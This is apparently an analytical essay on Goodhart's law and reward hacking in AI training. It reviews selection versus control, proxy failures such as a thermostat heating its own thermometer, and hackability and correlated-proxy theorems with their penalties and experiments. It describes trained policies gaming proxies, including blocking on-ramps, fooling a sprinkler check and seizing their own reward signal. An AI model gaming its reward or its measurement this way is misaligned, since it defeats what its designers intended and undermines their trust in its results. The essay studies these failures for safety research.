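Demski tries several sharper definitions of selection and control, but none fits every case. Perfect feedback doesn't define selection, because neural network training often has imperfect feedback, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Leaving later options unchanged isn't enough for selection either. A gambler facing several slot machines with fixed odds can try any machine at any time, but Demski counts this as control because every pull wins or loses real money. Under the best candidate, only the end result matters in selection, while every result along the way matters in control. Natural selection is a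 counterexample, because it never produces a final output, yet Demski considers it obviously selection. A commenter thought it had most of the features of control. The post ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analyzing a system rather than two kinds of system.

The *Selection vs Control* topic page on LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, lists follow-up posts by David Manheim, who sees a continuum between selection and control. In his example, engineers designing a rocket begin with equations simple enough to solve for the best answer, then simulate many designs, build and test a few, and finally launch one. Manheim calls the first stage "direct solution" and treats it as a further extreme because it involves no search. The middle stages are mostly selection, with each trial costing more as the design progresses, and the launch is pure control.

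Solving for the optimum directly can satisfy the theorems' argmax assumption without any trials. In the earlier example of extra lessons, an authority that trusts the straight-line estimate and has 20 hours to fill will immediately choose all 20, an amount that produces no extra learning. It will do so even though a random search would rarely find such a timetable.

A commenter on Demski's post went further and argued that people fall back on search when they don't know how their actions affect the result. To heat a hot tub from 60°F to 102°F, for example, nobody needs to compare heating schedules, because the best plan is to leave the heater on until the water is warm. Demski replied that search also works best with a good model, as in chess, where the rules are perfectly known.

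### The four variants in a cold building

Suppose someone wants a warm room and judges warmth by the thermometer on the wall. The true goal G is the room's temperature, and the proxy M is the thermometer reading. A selector walks through an unheated building and takes the room with the highest reading. A controller stays in one room and uses a thermostat to run the heating.

Regressional Goodhart needs selection. Suppose the rooms in a building average 18 degrees, and their temperatures and their thermometers' errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. By the shrinkage formula, a room that reads 24 is at 21 on average. But if thermostats heat every room until its thermometer reads 24, the rooms will average 24, because every room is included whatever its thermometer's error. The effect returns when the controller also selects. If the reading flickers and the thermostat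 switches off for good the first time it reaches 24, it will tend to stop when the error is upward. A controller that picks the plan with the highest estimated value is also subject to the optimizer's curse.

Extremal Goodhart can happen under selection or control. In Manheim's version of the selection case, designers keep choosing lighter rockets because they are cheaper, and miss a structural weakness that appears only in untested conditions. In a control case, if a thermostat is set to 24 degrees but its thermometer sticks at 23, the heating never switches off, even though nothing has compared any options. A controller may also reach extremes more easily than selection does. In the disc example, random draws almost never reach the edge, but a process that can raise the proxy step by step doesn't need a lucky draw to get there.

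Causal Goodhart happens only when the optimizer acts on the system. If a thermostat hangs above a radiator, the heating warms the thermometer first and may switch off while the rest of the room is still only 19 degrees. Someone who checked the thermometer while the heating was off would have found nothing wrong with it. Manheim points out that such failures don't take much optimization. Someone who wants to catch more water in a cup might move it towards a wall and break it.

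Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent to respond, but the optimizer can either select or intervene. Tenants who choose rooms by the thermometer reading are selecting, and landlords who know this can hang thermometers above the radiators and turn the heating on before a visit. A thermostat intervenes by controlling the heating, and a tenant can hold ice against a landlord's thermostat set to 19 to get a much warmer room.

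| Variant | Can it happen to a pure selector? | Can it happen to a simple controller? | Whose action does it require? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Yes | Only if it also selects, for example among moments or plans | Nobody's |
| Extremal | Yes | Yes | Nobody's |
| Causal | No | Yes | The optimizer's |
| Adversarial | Yes | Yes | Another agent's |

Only the causal variant requires the optimizer to intervene. Manheim and Garrabrant divide the variants the same way. The result is nearly true by definition, since a failure counts as causal under Garrabrant's sampling test only if sampling avoids it.

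It also depends on selection having no side effects, which is an idealization. Manheim imagines engineers who mean only to sample rocket designs, but test so many that the debris in orbit starts to hit later rockets. Adversaries can also respond to one round of selection in ways that change how good the next round's candidates are. If tenants choose by the thermometer reading this year, landlords may move the thermometers by next year.

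Manheim considers regressional and extremal failures especially harmful in selection, and causal failures more critical in control, because a controller cannot return the world to its starting point. This irreversibility is a good reason to worry more about causal failures in a controller, but it isn't part of what causes them. For example, a thermostat above a radiator fails every day, even though anyone could fix the problem by moving it.

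### Whether a controller has a proxy

In a comment on Manheim's posts, Demski tentatively proposed applying Goodhart's law only to selection, "except perhaps for the causal case". A selector gets explicit feedback, so one can compare the measure it uses with the goal people had in mind. Observers infer a controller's goal from where it steers the world, which leaves no separate proxy to compare with that goal. A controller might contain an explicit objective that differs from its builders' purpose, but Demski would call that plain misalignment. An explicit objective would also suggest that the controller plans, which is a form of selection. Demski thought even the causal case might arise only where selection is used to implement a controller.

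Manheim agreed that control is different because any gap between intention and outcome in a controller is an alignment problem, but still thought the connections were worth recording, especially for causal failures and for agents that seize control of their own reward signal. Demski, who had called the proposal "vague and fuzzy", then backed away from it and said only that the categories are harder to apply to controllers.

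The retreat seems right for any controller that somebody built for a purpose. The owner of a thermostat wants a warm room, but the thermostat responds to its temperature reading. Above a radiator, that reading can be high while the room is still cold, so the proxy fails even though the device does no search. Demski's difficulty is real for something like a plant, because nobody designed it and observers would have to infer both its proxy and its goal from the same behaviour.

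### Selecting policies that act

Machine learning usually combines selection and control. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), a base optimizer, usually some form of gradient descent, produces a model for a particular task. When the model is a policy, the base optimizer selects among policies, and each policy intervenes in the world.

Suppose the building's owner chooses a heating program by trial and error. The goal is the room's temperature minus half a degree for each unit of fuel. The proxy uses the thermometer's reading in place of the room's temperature. The owner tries each program for one night, and the room cools back to 18 degrees before the next trial.

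| Program | Reading | Room temperature | Fuel | Proxy M | Goal G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the heating off | 18 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Run all the radiators | 24 | 24 | 6 | 21 | 21 |
| Run only the radiator under the thermometer | 24 | 19 | 1 | 23.5 | 18.5 |

The owner picks the third program and gets a room at 19 degrees. Each trial correctly measures the effect of a program π on the proxy, E[M | do(π)], so the owner hasn't mistaken a correlation for a cause. But the trials don't measure the program's effect on G, E[G | do(π)]. Repeating them a thousand times wouldn't help, but adding a second thermometer on the far wall would.

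Garrabrant's sampling test gives different results here depending on what is sampled. If we sample ordinary nights with a high reading, the room is warm, so the failure looks causal. If we sample programs with a high score, the failure remains because the third program is still among them. The owner, who only compares fixed scores, faces an extremal failure, but the program responsible for it produces a causal failure.

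The owner is more likely to pick such a program when there are more programs to choose from. Suppose one program in 1,000 mainly heats the thermometer, and such programs always outscore the rest. The best of 10 random programs is one of them about 1% of the time, the best of 100 about 10%, and the best of 1,000 about 63%. With 10,000 it is almost certain. Stronger selection alone therefore makes interference more likely, even though it doesn't change how any program behaves.

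Training in a simulation changes which of these failures can occur. If the simulator leaves out the heat that rises from the radiator to the thermometer, the third program's trick doesn't raise its score, and it loses to the second. But other programs may then exploit errors in the simulator, and their high scores won't carry over to the real building. Demski makes the general point that a search inside a model can do only as well as the model allows, while the quality of the result depends on its real consequences.

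The policy may also run a search of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization* studies this possibility and calls such a learned optimizer a mesa-optimizer. Suppose the owner trained the program in a building with no radiator near the thermometer, then moved it to a building with a radiator under the thermometer. A program with a fixed rule to run all the radiators would keep running them all. A program that plans to maximize the reading, and has an accurate model of the new building, could pick the radiator under the thermometer on its first night, even though no trial had rewarded that choice.

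A co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization* gave a similar reason, in a comment, for focusing on systems that search. Given a very different input, a selector will still pick an output that scores well on its objective, while a controller without search seems more likely to stop working. The commenter had little confidence in this argument, because a system might behave coherently in a wide range of situations without any search, and the damage comes from the behaviour.

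### Internal search or outward behaviour

A reviewer of Demski's post thought the more important distinction was between searching internally and optimizing something in the world. The reviewer relied on Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* for the second kind. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting points to a small set of target configurations, even when disturbed along the way. For example, a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent still gets there if someone overwrites its current estimate halfway through. Builders with a blueprint put back a wall that someone removes overnight. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also qualifies, but a satellite doesn't, because it doesn't tend to return to its old orbit after a push.

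The reviewer treated internal search as a special case of outward optimization. A reply objected that a search with an inaccurate model may find plans that are excellent according to that model without steering anything in the world. A later reply separately objected to Flint's definition because an algebraic solver needn't start with a guess and gradually improve it.

*Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (Wentworth, 2021) makes another distinction, between searching the world itself and searching a model of it. To find which rock in a pile is heaviest without exceeding a reference weight, one can compare the rocks on a balance, or weigh them all, enter the weights in a spreadsheet, and run the same procedure there. The spreadsheet is reusable, but it introduces new errors. The scale may drift, the data may be corrupt, or someone may fetch the wrong rock at the end.

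Flint's definition is useful for judging how hard it will be to stop a system by disturbing it, and internal search matters for predicting what a system will do in new circumstances. Wentworth's distinction helps locate regressional error, since each spreadsheet entry is a proxy for a rock's true weight. But none of these shows which failures need intervention. Searching the spreadsheet and searching with a balance both leave the rocks unchanged, so neither can produce causal Goodhart. Demski's distinction is better for identifying failures that need intervention, provided one asks separately whether the search changes the world and whether the chosen option does.

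### Which theorems describe which optimizer

The shrinkage formula, the optimizer's curse and the threshold theorems describe a selector, which chooses from a fixed set or distribution of options without changing their scores. They apply to trained policies only if the reference distribution is over policies and M and G are the results of running each one. For example, if readings differed from room temperatures by light-tailed error on ordinary nights, we could not infer how the error is distributed across heating programs.

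Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is closer to pure control. Their robot moves a single world continuously through its feasible states and has no trials it could discard. Everitt and colleagues' causal diagrams also describe an agent that acts, although it may choose its actions by comparing plans. Hennessy and Goodhart's statistician selects a formula, but must allow for how people respond once it is public.

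Most results about Markov decision processes belong to the mixed case. Skalse and colleagues compare policies, as do Karwowski and colleagues, who follow a path through the space of policies. Marklund and colleagues assume that the agent executes the best policy for the proxy. A policy's visit counts include the effects of its own actions, so these theorems can cover causal failures without a separate theory of intervention, but only if the model's states include whatever the policy can interfere with. If a model of the heating example recorded a single temperature for the whole room, the reading and the room temperature would be the same number, so the proxy would look perfect and no theorem applied to that model could reveal that the room was cold.

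## Hackability: when improving a proxy reward can never hurt

Suppose a model's states do include everything a policy can interfere with. Skalse and colleagues worked out when there is then a proxy reward that no agent can raise while lowering the true reward. If policies can vary continuously, the only useful proxies with this property rank every policy exactly as the true reward does.

### The definitions and a cleaning robot

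As before, two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are hackable on a set of policies if it contains a reversed pair, π and π′, with

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

where J is expected total reward. If there is no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable. Both inequalities are strict, so an unhackable proxy may tie two policies that differ in true reward, or separate two policies that tie.

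An unhackable pair is uninteresting if the two rewards are equivalent, meaning they rank all the policies in the set the same way, or if either reward is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value. An equivalent proxy is as good as the true reward, and a trivial proxy gives an agent nothing to improve. Skalse and colleagues ask whether any other unhackable pairs exist. They also define a simplification, a proxy that keeps every tie in the true reward, reverses no ranking and adds at least one new tie.

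Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its reward is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans.

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | Swapping the kitchen for another room costs nothing |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone (true value 1) outscores the bedroom and kitchen together (2) |
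| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic and bedroom (2.5) outscore the kitchen (3) |

The proxy can safely leave out details here as long as their combined value is no more than that of any single detail it includes. Skalse and colleagues found no simpler general test than checking every pair of room combinations. Of the two safe proxies, the one that values all rooms equally is a simplification, but the one that ignores the kitchen isn't, because the attic and the kitchen have the same true value and different proxy values.

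All of this assumes that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also clean a room on some days and not others, and the designer's proxy leaves out the kitchen. Cleaning only the attic, every other day, earns 0.5 a day on both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen, every day, earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The proxy now ranks these two policies in the opposite order from the true reward, which makes it hackable.

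### Why policies that can vary continuously rule out safe proxies

This happens in every environment. A set of policies is open if, for each policy in the set, every small enough change to its action probabilities gives another policy in the set. Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that if two non-trivial rewards are unhackable as a pair on a set of policies that contains an open set, they must be equivalent on that set. The theorem applies to the set of all policies, since that set contains an open set. Skalse and colleagues write in their abstract that one of the two rewards must be constant, but this leaves out the case where the two are equivalent.

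The proof relies on expected reward being linear in visit counts, so that each reward function rises fastest in one fixed direction. For a two-dimensional case, let x be the share of days on which the robot cleans the attic and y the share on which it cleans the kitchen. The true reward is x + y, with direction (1, 1), and the proxy is x + 0.9y, with direction (1, 0.9). Now change the policy by a step proportional to (1, −1.05), which means more attic and less kitchen:

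$$\Delta G = 1-1.05=-0.05,\qquad \Delta M = 1-0.9\times1.05=+0.055$$

The step lowers the true reward and raises the proxy. It still does both when shrunk by any factor, and a small enough version fits inside any open set.

A step that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward exists whenever the two directions differ. If they are opposite, every step that raises the proxy does this. The rewards are unhackable only if they share a direction, in which case they rank policies alike within the open set and, by linearity, everywhere else. Skalse and colleagues complete the proof by showing that an agent can take these steps. If a policy gives every action a nonzero probability, small changes to those probabilities can move its visit counts in every direction that the environment allows.

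*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the same theorem differently. At each policy, it compares the directions in which small changes to the action probabilities raise each reward fastest. If these directions differ at any policy in the open set, a small step raises one reward and lowers the other. If they agree everywhere in the set, the two rewards rank all policies alike. The same argument covers the paper's main subject, an agent that has the right reward but a wrong model of its environment.

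### How little the verdict reveals

In the two-room example, the proxy is hackable but almost harmless. Of the directions of change that raise the proxy, only about one in 60 lowers the true reward. The worst switch that raises the proxy is from cleaning only the kitchen every day to cleaning only the attic on slightly more than 90% of days, which lowers the true reward by about 0.1 out of a possible 2. An agent that maximizes the proxy cleans both rooms every day, which also maximizes the true reward.

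If the proxy is instead −x − y, an agent that maximizes it cleans nothing and earns no true reward. This proxy is also hackable, and the definition does not distinguish it from the harmless one.

Corollary 2 shows that Theorem 1 still applies even after we exclude bad policies or very random ones. The theorem holds for the set of all policies within ε of the best value, for any ε above zero. It also holds for the set of all policies that give some action at least probability δ in every state, for any δ below 1. It applies in both cases because each set contains an open set.

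The greenhouse watering robot shows how large the loss can be within these sets. The true reward is still 3 for watering the roses and 4 for watering the beans, but the designer now sets the proxy rewards at 2 and 4. The roses policy earns a true reward of 6 and a proxy reward of 4, while the beans policy earns 4 on both. A variant of the roses policy waters the roses 99% of the time and otherwise rolls away and comes straight back. It earns a true reward of 5.91 and a proxy reward of 3.94. Switching from this variant to the beans policy raises the proxy reward by 0.06 and lowers the true reward by 1.91, even though both policies are within 0.06 of the best proxy reward and at least 99% predictable in every state.

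The loss is large because "near-optimal" here means near-optimal under the proxy. Switching between policies within ε of the best true reward could lose at most ε, but a designer who sees only the proxy cannot tell which policies these are.

### Why finite sets are different

If the greenhouse robot can't act at random, it has only three distinct behaviours: staying with the roses, moving to the beans, and rolling back and forth. Lowering the reward for watering the roses from its true value of 3 doesn't change the ranking of these policies until the reward reaches 2, where the roses and beans policies tie. Below 2, the beans policy ranks above the roses policy, and the proxy is hackable. The proxy with 2 for roses is therefore unhackable on these three policies, and it is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

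Skalse and colleagues prove their Theorem 2 in the same way. They move continuously from the true reward to its negative, which reverses every ranking. With finitely many policies, there is a first moment when two policies that used to differ become tied. No ranking has reversed yet, so the reward at that moment is unhackable. An open set of policies has no such moment, because it contains pairs whose true values are arbitrarily close, and any change in the reward's direction, however small, reverses some of them.

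The path from the true reward to its negative must avoid trivial rewards. Skalse and colleagues thought such a path existed whenever at least two policies have different visit counts, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this isn't enough. If there are only two policies, tying them makes the reward trivial, so every interesting proxy is hackable. The same is true if all the visit counts lie on one line. With at least three policies whose visit counts don't lie on one line, like the robot's, the path can go around the trivial rewards and the theorem holds.

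Theorem 3 is a test for whether a reward has a non-trivial simplification on a finite set of policies. A simplification must keep all existing ties, so a reward with many independent ties may have no non-trivial simplification. As printed, the test requires the number of independent directions in which tied policies differ to be at least two smaller than the number of linearly independent visit-count vectors. The correct gap is three, because every policy's visit counts add up to 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so one of the independent vectors has no effect on rankings.

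An example in the paper by Skalse and colleagues confirms the correction. A process with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies, and one reward function gives them values in the ratio 1, 1, 3 and 5. With one tie and three independent vectors, this reward passes the printed test, but adding any further tie makes all four policies equal in value. The paper's corollary that a reward with no ties always has a non-trivial simplification needs the same correction, because it is false when there are two policies.

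On an infinite policy set with no open subset, a proxy may be hackable or unhackable. The greenhouse proxy that ties roses and beans is unhackable if the available policies are pure rolling and every mixture of roses and beans, since all the mixtures tie. It is hackable if they are the beans policy and every mixture of roses and rolling, because the careless roses policy is among them.

A real agent stores its probabilities with limited precision, so it has finitely many policies. Theorem 2 then guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists, but not that the designer's proxy is one. For example, if the greenhouse robot could use any whole percentage as a probability, the careless roses policy would be available, and a proxy of 2 for roses would be hackable. An unhackable proxy would have to be closer to the true reward.

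### Objections that Skalse and colleagues accept

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", partly because it is symmetric and so ignores which reward the agent is optimizing. If a proxy for washing dishes undervalues solving climate change, the definition counts this as an inversion like any other, but it hardly matters because an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Simple behaviours with high true reward and low proxy reward do matter, because they may appear early in training and lead people to trust the proxy before further optimization removes them. Skalse and colleagues suggest weighting each inversion by how likely optimization is to encounter it, but this would require assumptions about the optimizer that their definition was meant to avoid.

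They also suggest ignoring small inversions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for wrong models of the environment, counting an inversion only if both gaps exceed some ε. In the two-room example, no inversion counts once ε reaches 0.05. Whenever the proxy and the true reward differ by at most d for every action in every state, their expected totals differ by at most d/(1 − γ), so no inversion has both gaps larger than that.

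The paper derives how far ahead an agent can safely plan with a wrong model of the environment. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and for every action the model misplaces at most 0.1% of the probability of what happens next. Then no inversion has both gaps above 1 as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most about 32 steps. Like Theorem 1, this result holds however the agent searches.

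A hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues say that researchers need extensive experiments to learn when it does, and how often trained systems cheat is a separate question. They still conclude that a reward for a narrow task will be hackable with respect to people's broader values, and that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". They sensibly recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deployment. But "cannot be safely optimized" goes further than the theorem, since the two-room proxy is hackable and an agent can safely maximize it.

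### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a less demanding definition. It uses a base policy, such as the way people currently drive, to exclude absurd proxies, like the negative of the true reward, and to set a threshold for how bad a result must be to count as hacking.

A proxy is r-correlated if it has correlation r > 0 with the true reward over the reference distribution, which is the distribution of states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the base policy does.

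In their traffic simulation, self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward falls as total commuting time rises. The proxy is average speed, which correlates with the true reward under ordinary driving. But cars trained to maximize average speed block the on-ramps, which keeps the highway fast and leaves everyone on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

Under this definition, whether a proxy is hackable depends on the base policy. Suppose the greenhouse designer rewards only the beans, so that the best proxy policy earns a true reward of 4. If the base policy acts at random, it earns 3.25, so the proxy is not hackable. If the base policy waters 90% of the time at the roses and half the time at the beans, it earns 5.31, so the same proxy is hackable. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the proxy is hackable in both cases.

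### A guarantee based on distance from the base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. Let μ be a policy's visit counts divided by their total, so that they add up to 1. Write G and M for the average true and proxy reward per step, and σ for the standard deviation of each reward under the base policy π₀. Then

$$\frac{G(\pi)-G(\pi_0)}{\sigma_G}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{M(\pi)-M(\pi_0)}{\sigma_M}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

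$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\left(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)\right)^2}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)}$$

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' visit distributions. It is large when the new policy often does things the base policy rarely does, and infinite when the new policy does something the base policy never does.

The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, then subtracting r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the base policy to another changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The remainder can therefore contribute at most √((1 − r²)χ²) to the proxy's gain, and any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

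For the greenhouse designer who rewards only beans, the bound gives these results for a switch to the beans policy, in terms of total discounted reward:

| Base policy | Its true reward | Correlation r | Guaranteed change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 3.25 | 0.54 | At least +0.30 | +0.75 |
| Mostly waters the roses | 5.31 | 0.24 | At least −2.81 | −1.31 |

The bound proves that maximizing a hackable proxy improves on the random base policy, but it correctly gives no such guarantee for the better base policy.

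The result suggests training an agent to maximize the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The bound is zero for the base policy, so an agent that maximizes the bound never does worse than the base policy, but it may not do better. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where some policy improves on the base policy in both rewards, but no policy raises the bound above zero.

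### Why the kind of penalty matters

The usual penalty for language models is the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities of each action. In the earlier example of Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed construction, the KL divergence is only about 0.02, but the chi-squared divergence is about a million.

Penalizing changes in actions can also miss large changes in which states the agent visits. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty in a broad family of such penalties, including KL, can guarantee an improvement in true reward. In their counterexample, the agent can leave a state with high true reward for one with low true reward, and the proxy rewards leaving. With a discount factor of 0.99, the base policy leaves on 1% of steps. A policy that leaves on 2% of steps barely changes its actions, but of the time it spends in these two states, the share in the good one falls from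 a half to a third. For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, the distinction between changes in actions and changes in states visited disappears, because its answers do not affect which prompt it sees.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings: traffic, a pandemic simulation whose proxy leaves out the political damage from lockdowns, an insulin controller whose proxy emphasizes the cost of insulin, a chatbot, and a small grid where a robot can make all its tomatoes look watered by standing in a sprinkler. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs.

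| Setting | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

In every setting, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimizing it without a penalty did worse than the base policy. Optimizing it with the chi-squared penalty did better than the base policy in every setting. But the table shows each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer could not observe. The chatbot's "true" reward was also just the score from a larger reward model, which Laidlaw and colleagues found could be hacked with enough optimization.

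### The worst-case version

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* assumes only that the true reward is one of the many rewards with correlation r to the proxy, and trains the agent for the worst of them. After rescaling, every such reward is r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times something uncorrelated with the proxy under the base policy. The worst case is the uncorrelated part that most disfavours the new policy. If m is the proxy's gain in standard deviations, the true reward changes by at least

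$$r\,m-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}$$

standard deviations. In the greenhouse, this gives +0.32 instead of +0.30 for the random base policy, and −1.77 instead of −2.81 for the better one. A little algebra shows that both bounds become positive at the same point, when m exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²). They therefore certify exactly the same policies as improvements. They differ in how much improvement they guarantee, and so in which policy an agent will choose when it maximizes them.

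In experiments on the same five settings, the worst-case method had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and remained competitive on the true reward. The better worst-case returns are expected, since the method maximizes them directly. A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which rules out implausible worst cases and shows which features the policy is most vulnerable to. The variant's advantage shrank when the true reward included features absent from training.

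Both methods have trouble with states the base policy never visits, because the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward is there. In theory the penalty for visiting such states is infinite. In practice a neural network estimates it, and with the original training schedule the estimate was poor enough that agents still visited them. Training the network longer greatly reduced these visits. The designer must also choose r without seeing the true reward, and the paper acknowledges that there is no principled way to do so. After trials of several values, its experiments used values between 0.3 and 0.9.

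### What each definition assumes about the optimizer

Skalse and colleagues assume nothing about how the optimizer searches, so whether a proxy is hackable under their definition depends on which policies count as available. If the only two are the policy that maximizes the proxy and a base policy that scores lower on it, the proxy is hackable exactly when the proxy-maximizing policy earns less true reward than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same criterion but also require the proxy to be correlated with the true reward, so much of the difference between the two definitions is about which policies the optimizer might reach.

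Laidlaw and colleagues' label "hackable" depends on the argmax assumption. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call a proxy "misspecified" if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the best possible, and this label depends on the same assumption. Suppose three policies, in order of increasing proxy reward, have true rewards of 3, 1 and 5, and the first is the base policy. The proxy is not hackable, because the policy with the highest proxy reward has a true reward of 5. But an agent that learns imperfectly and stops at the second policy does worse than the base policy.

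Their bound avoids this problem because it holds for any policy, whether or not that policy maximizes the proxy. It depends on how far the policy has moved from the base policy, as measured by χ². Human drivers almost never stop permanently on an on-ramp, so a policy that blocks the ramps has an enormous χ², and the bound correctly gives no assurance about it. For the same reason, the bound would also give no assurance about an excellent policy that relied on manoeuvres no human driver had tried.

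## Utility loss when the objective leaves something out

Skalse and colleagues' theorems show that some change would raise the proxy and do harm, but they don't show that maximizing the proxy does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a result about maximizing proxies that leave out part of what people value. In their model, a state of the world s is a list of L numbers, called attributes, and the true goal G rises with every attribute. The proxy M depends on only J < L of the attributes and rises with each of those. A resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states are feasible. C also rises with every attribute, so once the resources are used up, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute also has a floor, or minimum value.

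The optimizer is the black-box robot described earlier. It may take any continuous path through the feasible states as long as it eventually maximizes the proxy.

### A recommender with four aims

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that ranks content for users. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and G is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers leave it out, along with diversity, and use ad revenue plus engagement quality as the proxy.

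Suppose that ad revenue and engagement quality start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and no attribute can fall below 0. This uses all the resources, since 1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100. If the robot treats the attributes within each pair equally, the ranking goes through these states:

| Ad revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy M | Goal G |
|---|---|---|---|
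| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.4 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The goal rises at first because, with squared costs, a low attribute takes few resources to raise. It peaks when all four attributes are equal and drops below its starting value only in the last row, where the robot gives up all the remaining diversity and well-being to raise the proxy by 1%.

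The robot could reach the same outcome in other ways. For example, it could immediately cut diversity and well-being to 0, which would lower the goal to 2, and then raise ad revenue and engagement quality.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also plot the results for every other pair of attributes, and the goal ends below its starting value each time. The result depends on how many attributes the proxy includes. With one attribute, the goal would end at 10, but with three it would end at 17.3, above the initial 16, so an incomplete proxy can still be worth maximizing.

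### Why unmentioned attributes fall to the floor

By Theorem 1, if a process settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor in that state. If diversity were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise ad revenue slightly. The new state would be feasible and have a higher M, so the old state didn't maximize the proxy.

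The computer scientist Stuart Russell had described this informally, writing that a system optimizing only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values" (quoted in Neth).

The theorem doesn't imply a loss. In the three-attribute case above, the missing attribute falls to 0 and the goal still improves.

### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For every number u, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have a goal value of at least u, ignoring the floors, must form a compact set. Here, compact means that every attribute is bounded above and below within the set. If this condition holds, then for any u, maximizing any incomplete proxy brings the goal value to u or below, provided that an unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor.

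Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the recommender meets this theorem's conditions, but the example can't show an unlimited loss. The square of a negative attribute grows as the attribute falls, so pushing diversity below 0 would use resources instead of freeing them. The robot would therefore stop at 0 even if the floor were −100.

Neth's earlier example works better. In it, someone values happiness x and beauty y equally but maximizes only happiness, subject to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The table shows the result of maximizing happiness for different minimum levels of beauty.

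| Floor on beauty | Final happiness | Final goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Happiness can never exceed 4.33, but each reduction in beauty still frees some resources for it, so a perfect maximizer will reduce beauty all the way to its floor, however small the gain in happiness. Lowering the floor to −1 therefore turns the small utility gain from a start at (2, 2) into a loss.

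The proof of Theorem 2 extends the argument for Theorem 1. The set of feasible states with a goal of at least −5 is compact, so one of them has the highest happiness, and in that state beauty is about −9.3. If the floor on beauty is lower than that, the robot can give up a little more beauty for a little more happiness and reach a state with a higher proxy value than any state with a goal of at least −5. A process that comes close enough to the maximum of the proxy must therefore end up with a goal below −5. The same argument works for −5,000 or any other number.

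Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without compactness some incomplete proxy avoids this loss. If the set isn't compact, some attribute can go to infinity while the goal stays above a fixed level. They construct a proxy that keeps rising along these states and a path that keeps returning to them. Neth gives a simple example with the constraint x + y ≤ 5 and the goal x + 2y. Each unit moved from x to y raises the goal by 1, so maximizing y alone, with a floor of −100 on x, brings the goal to 110. Maximizing x alone, with the same floor on y, brings it to −95. The choice of proxy matters a great deal here, whereas under compactness every incomplete proxy fails if the floor is low enough.

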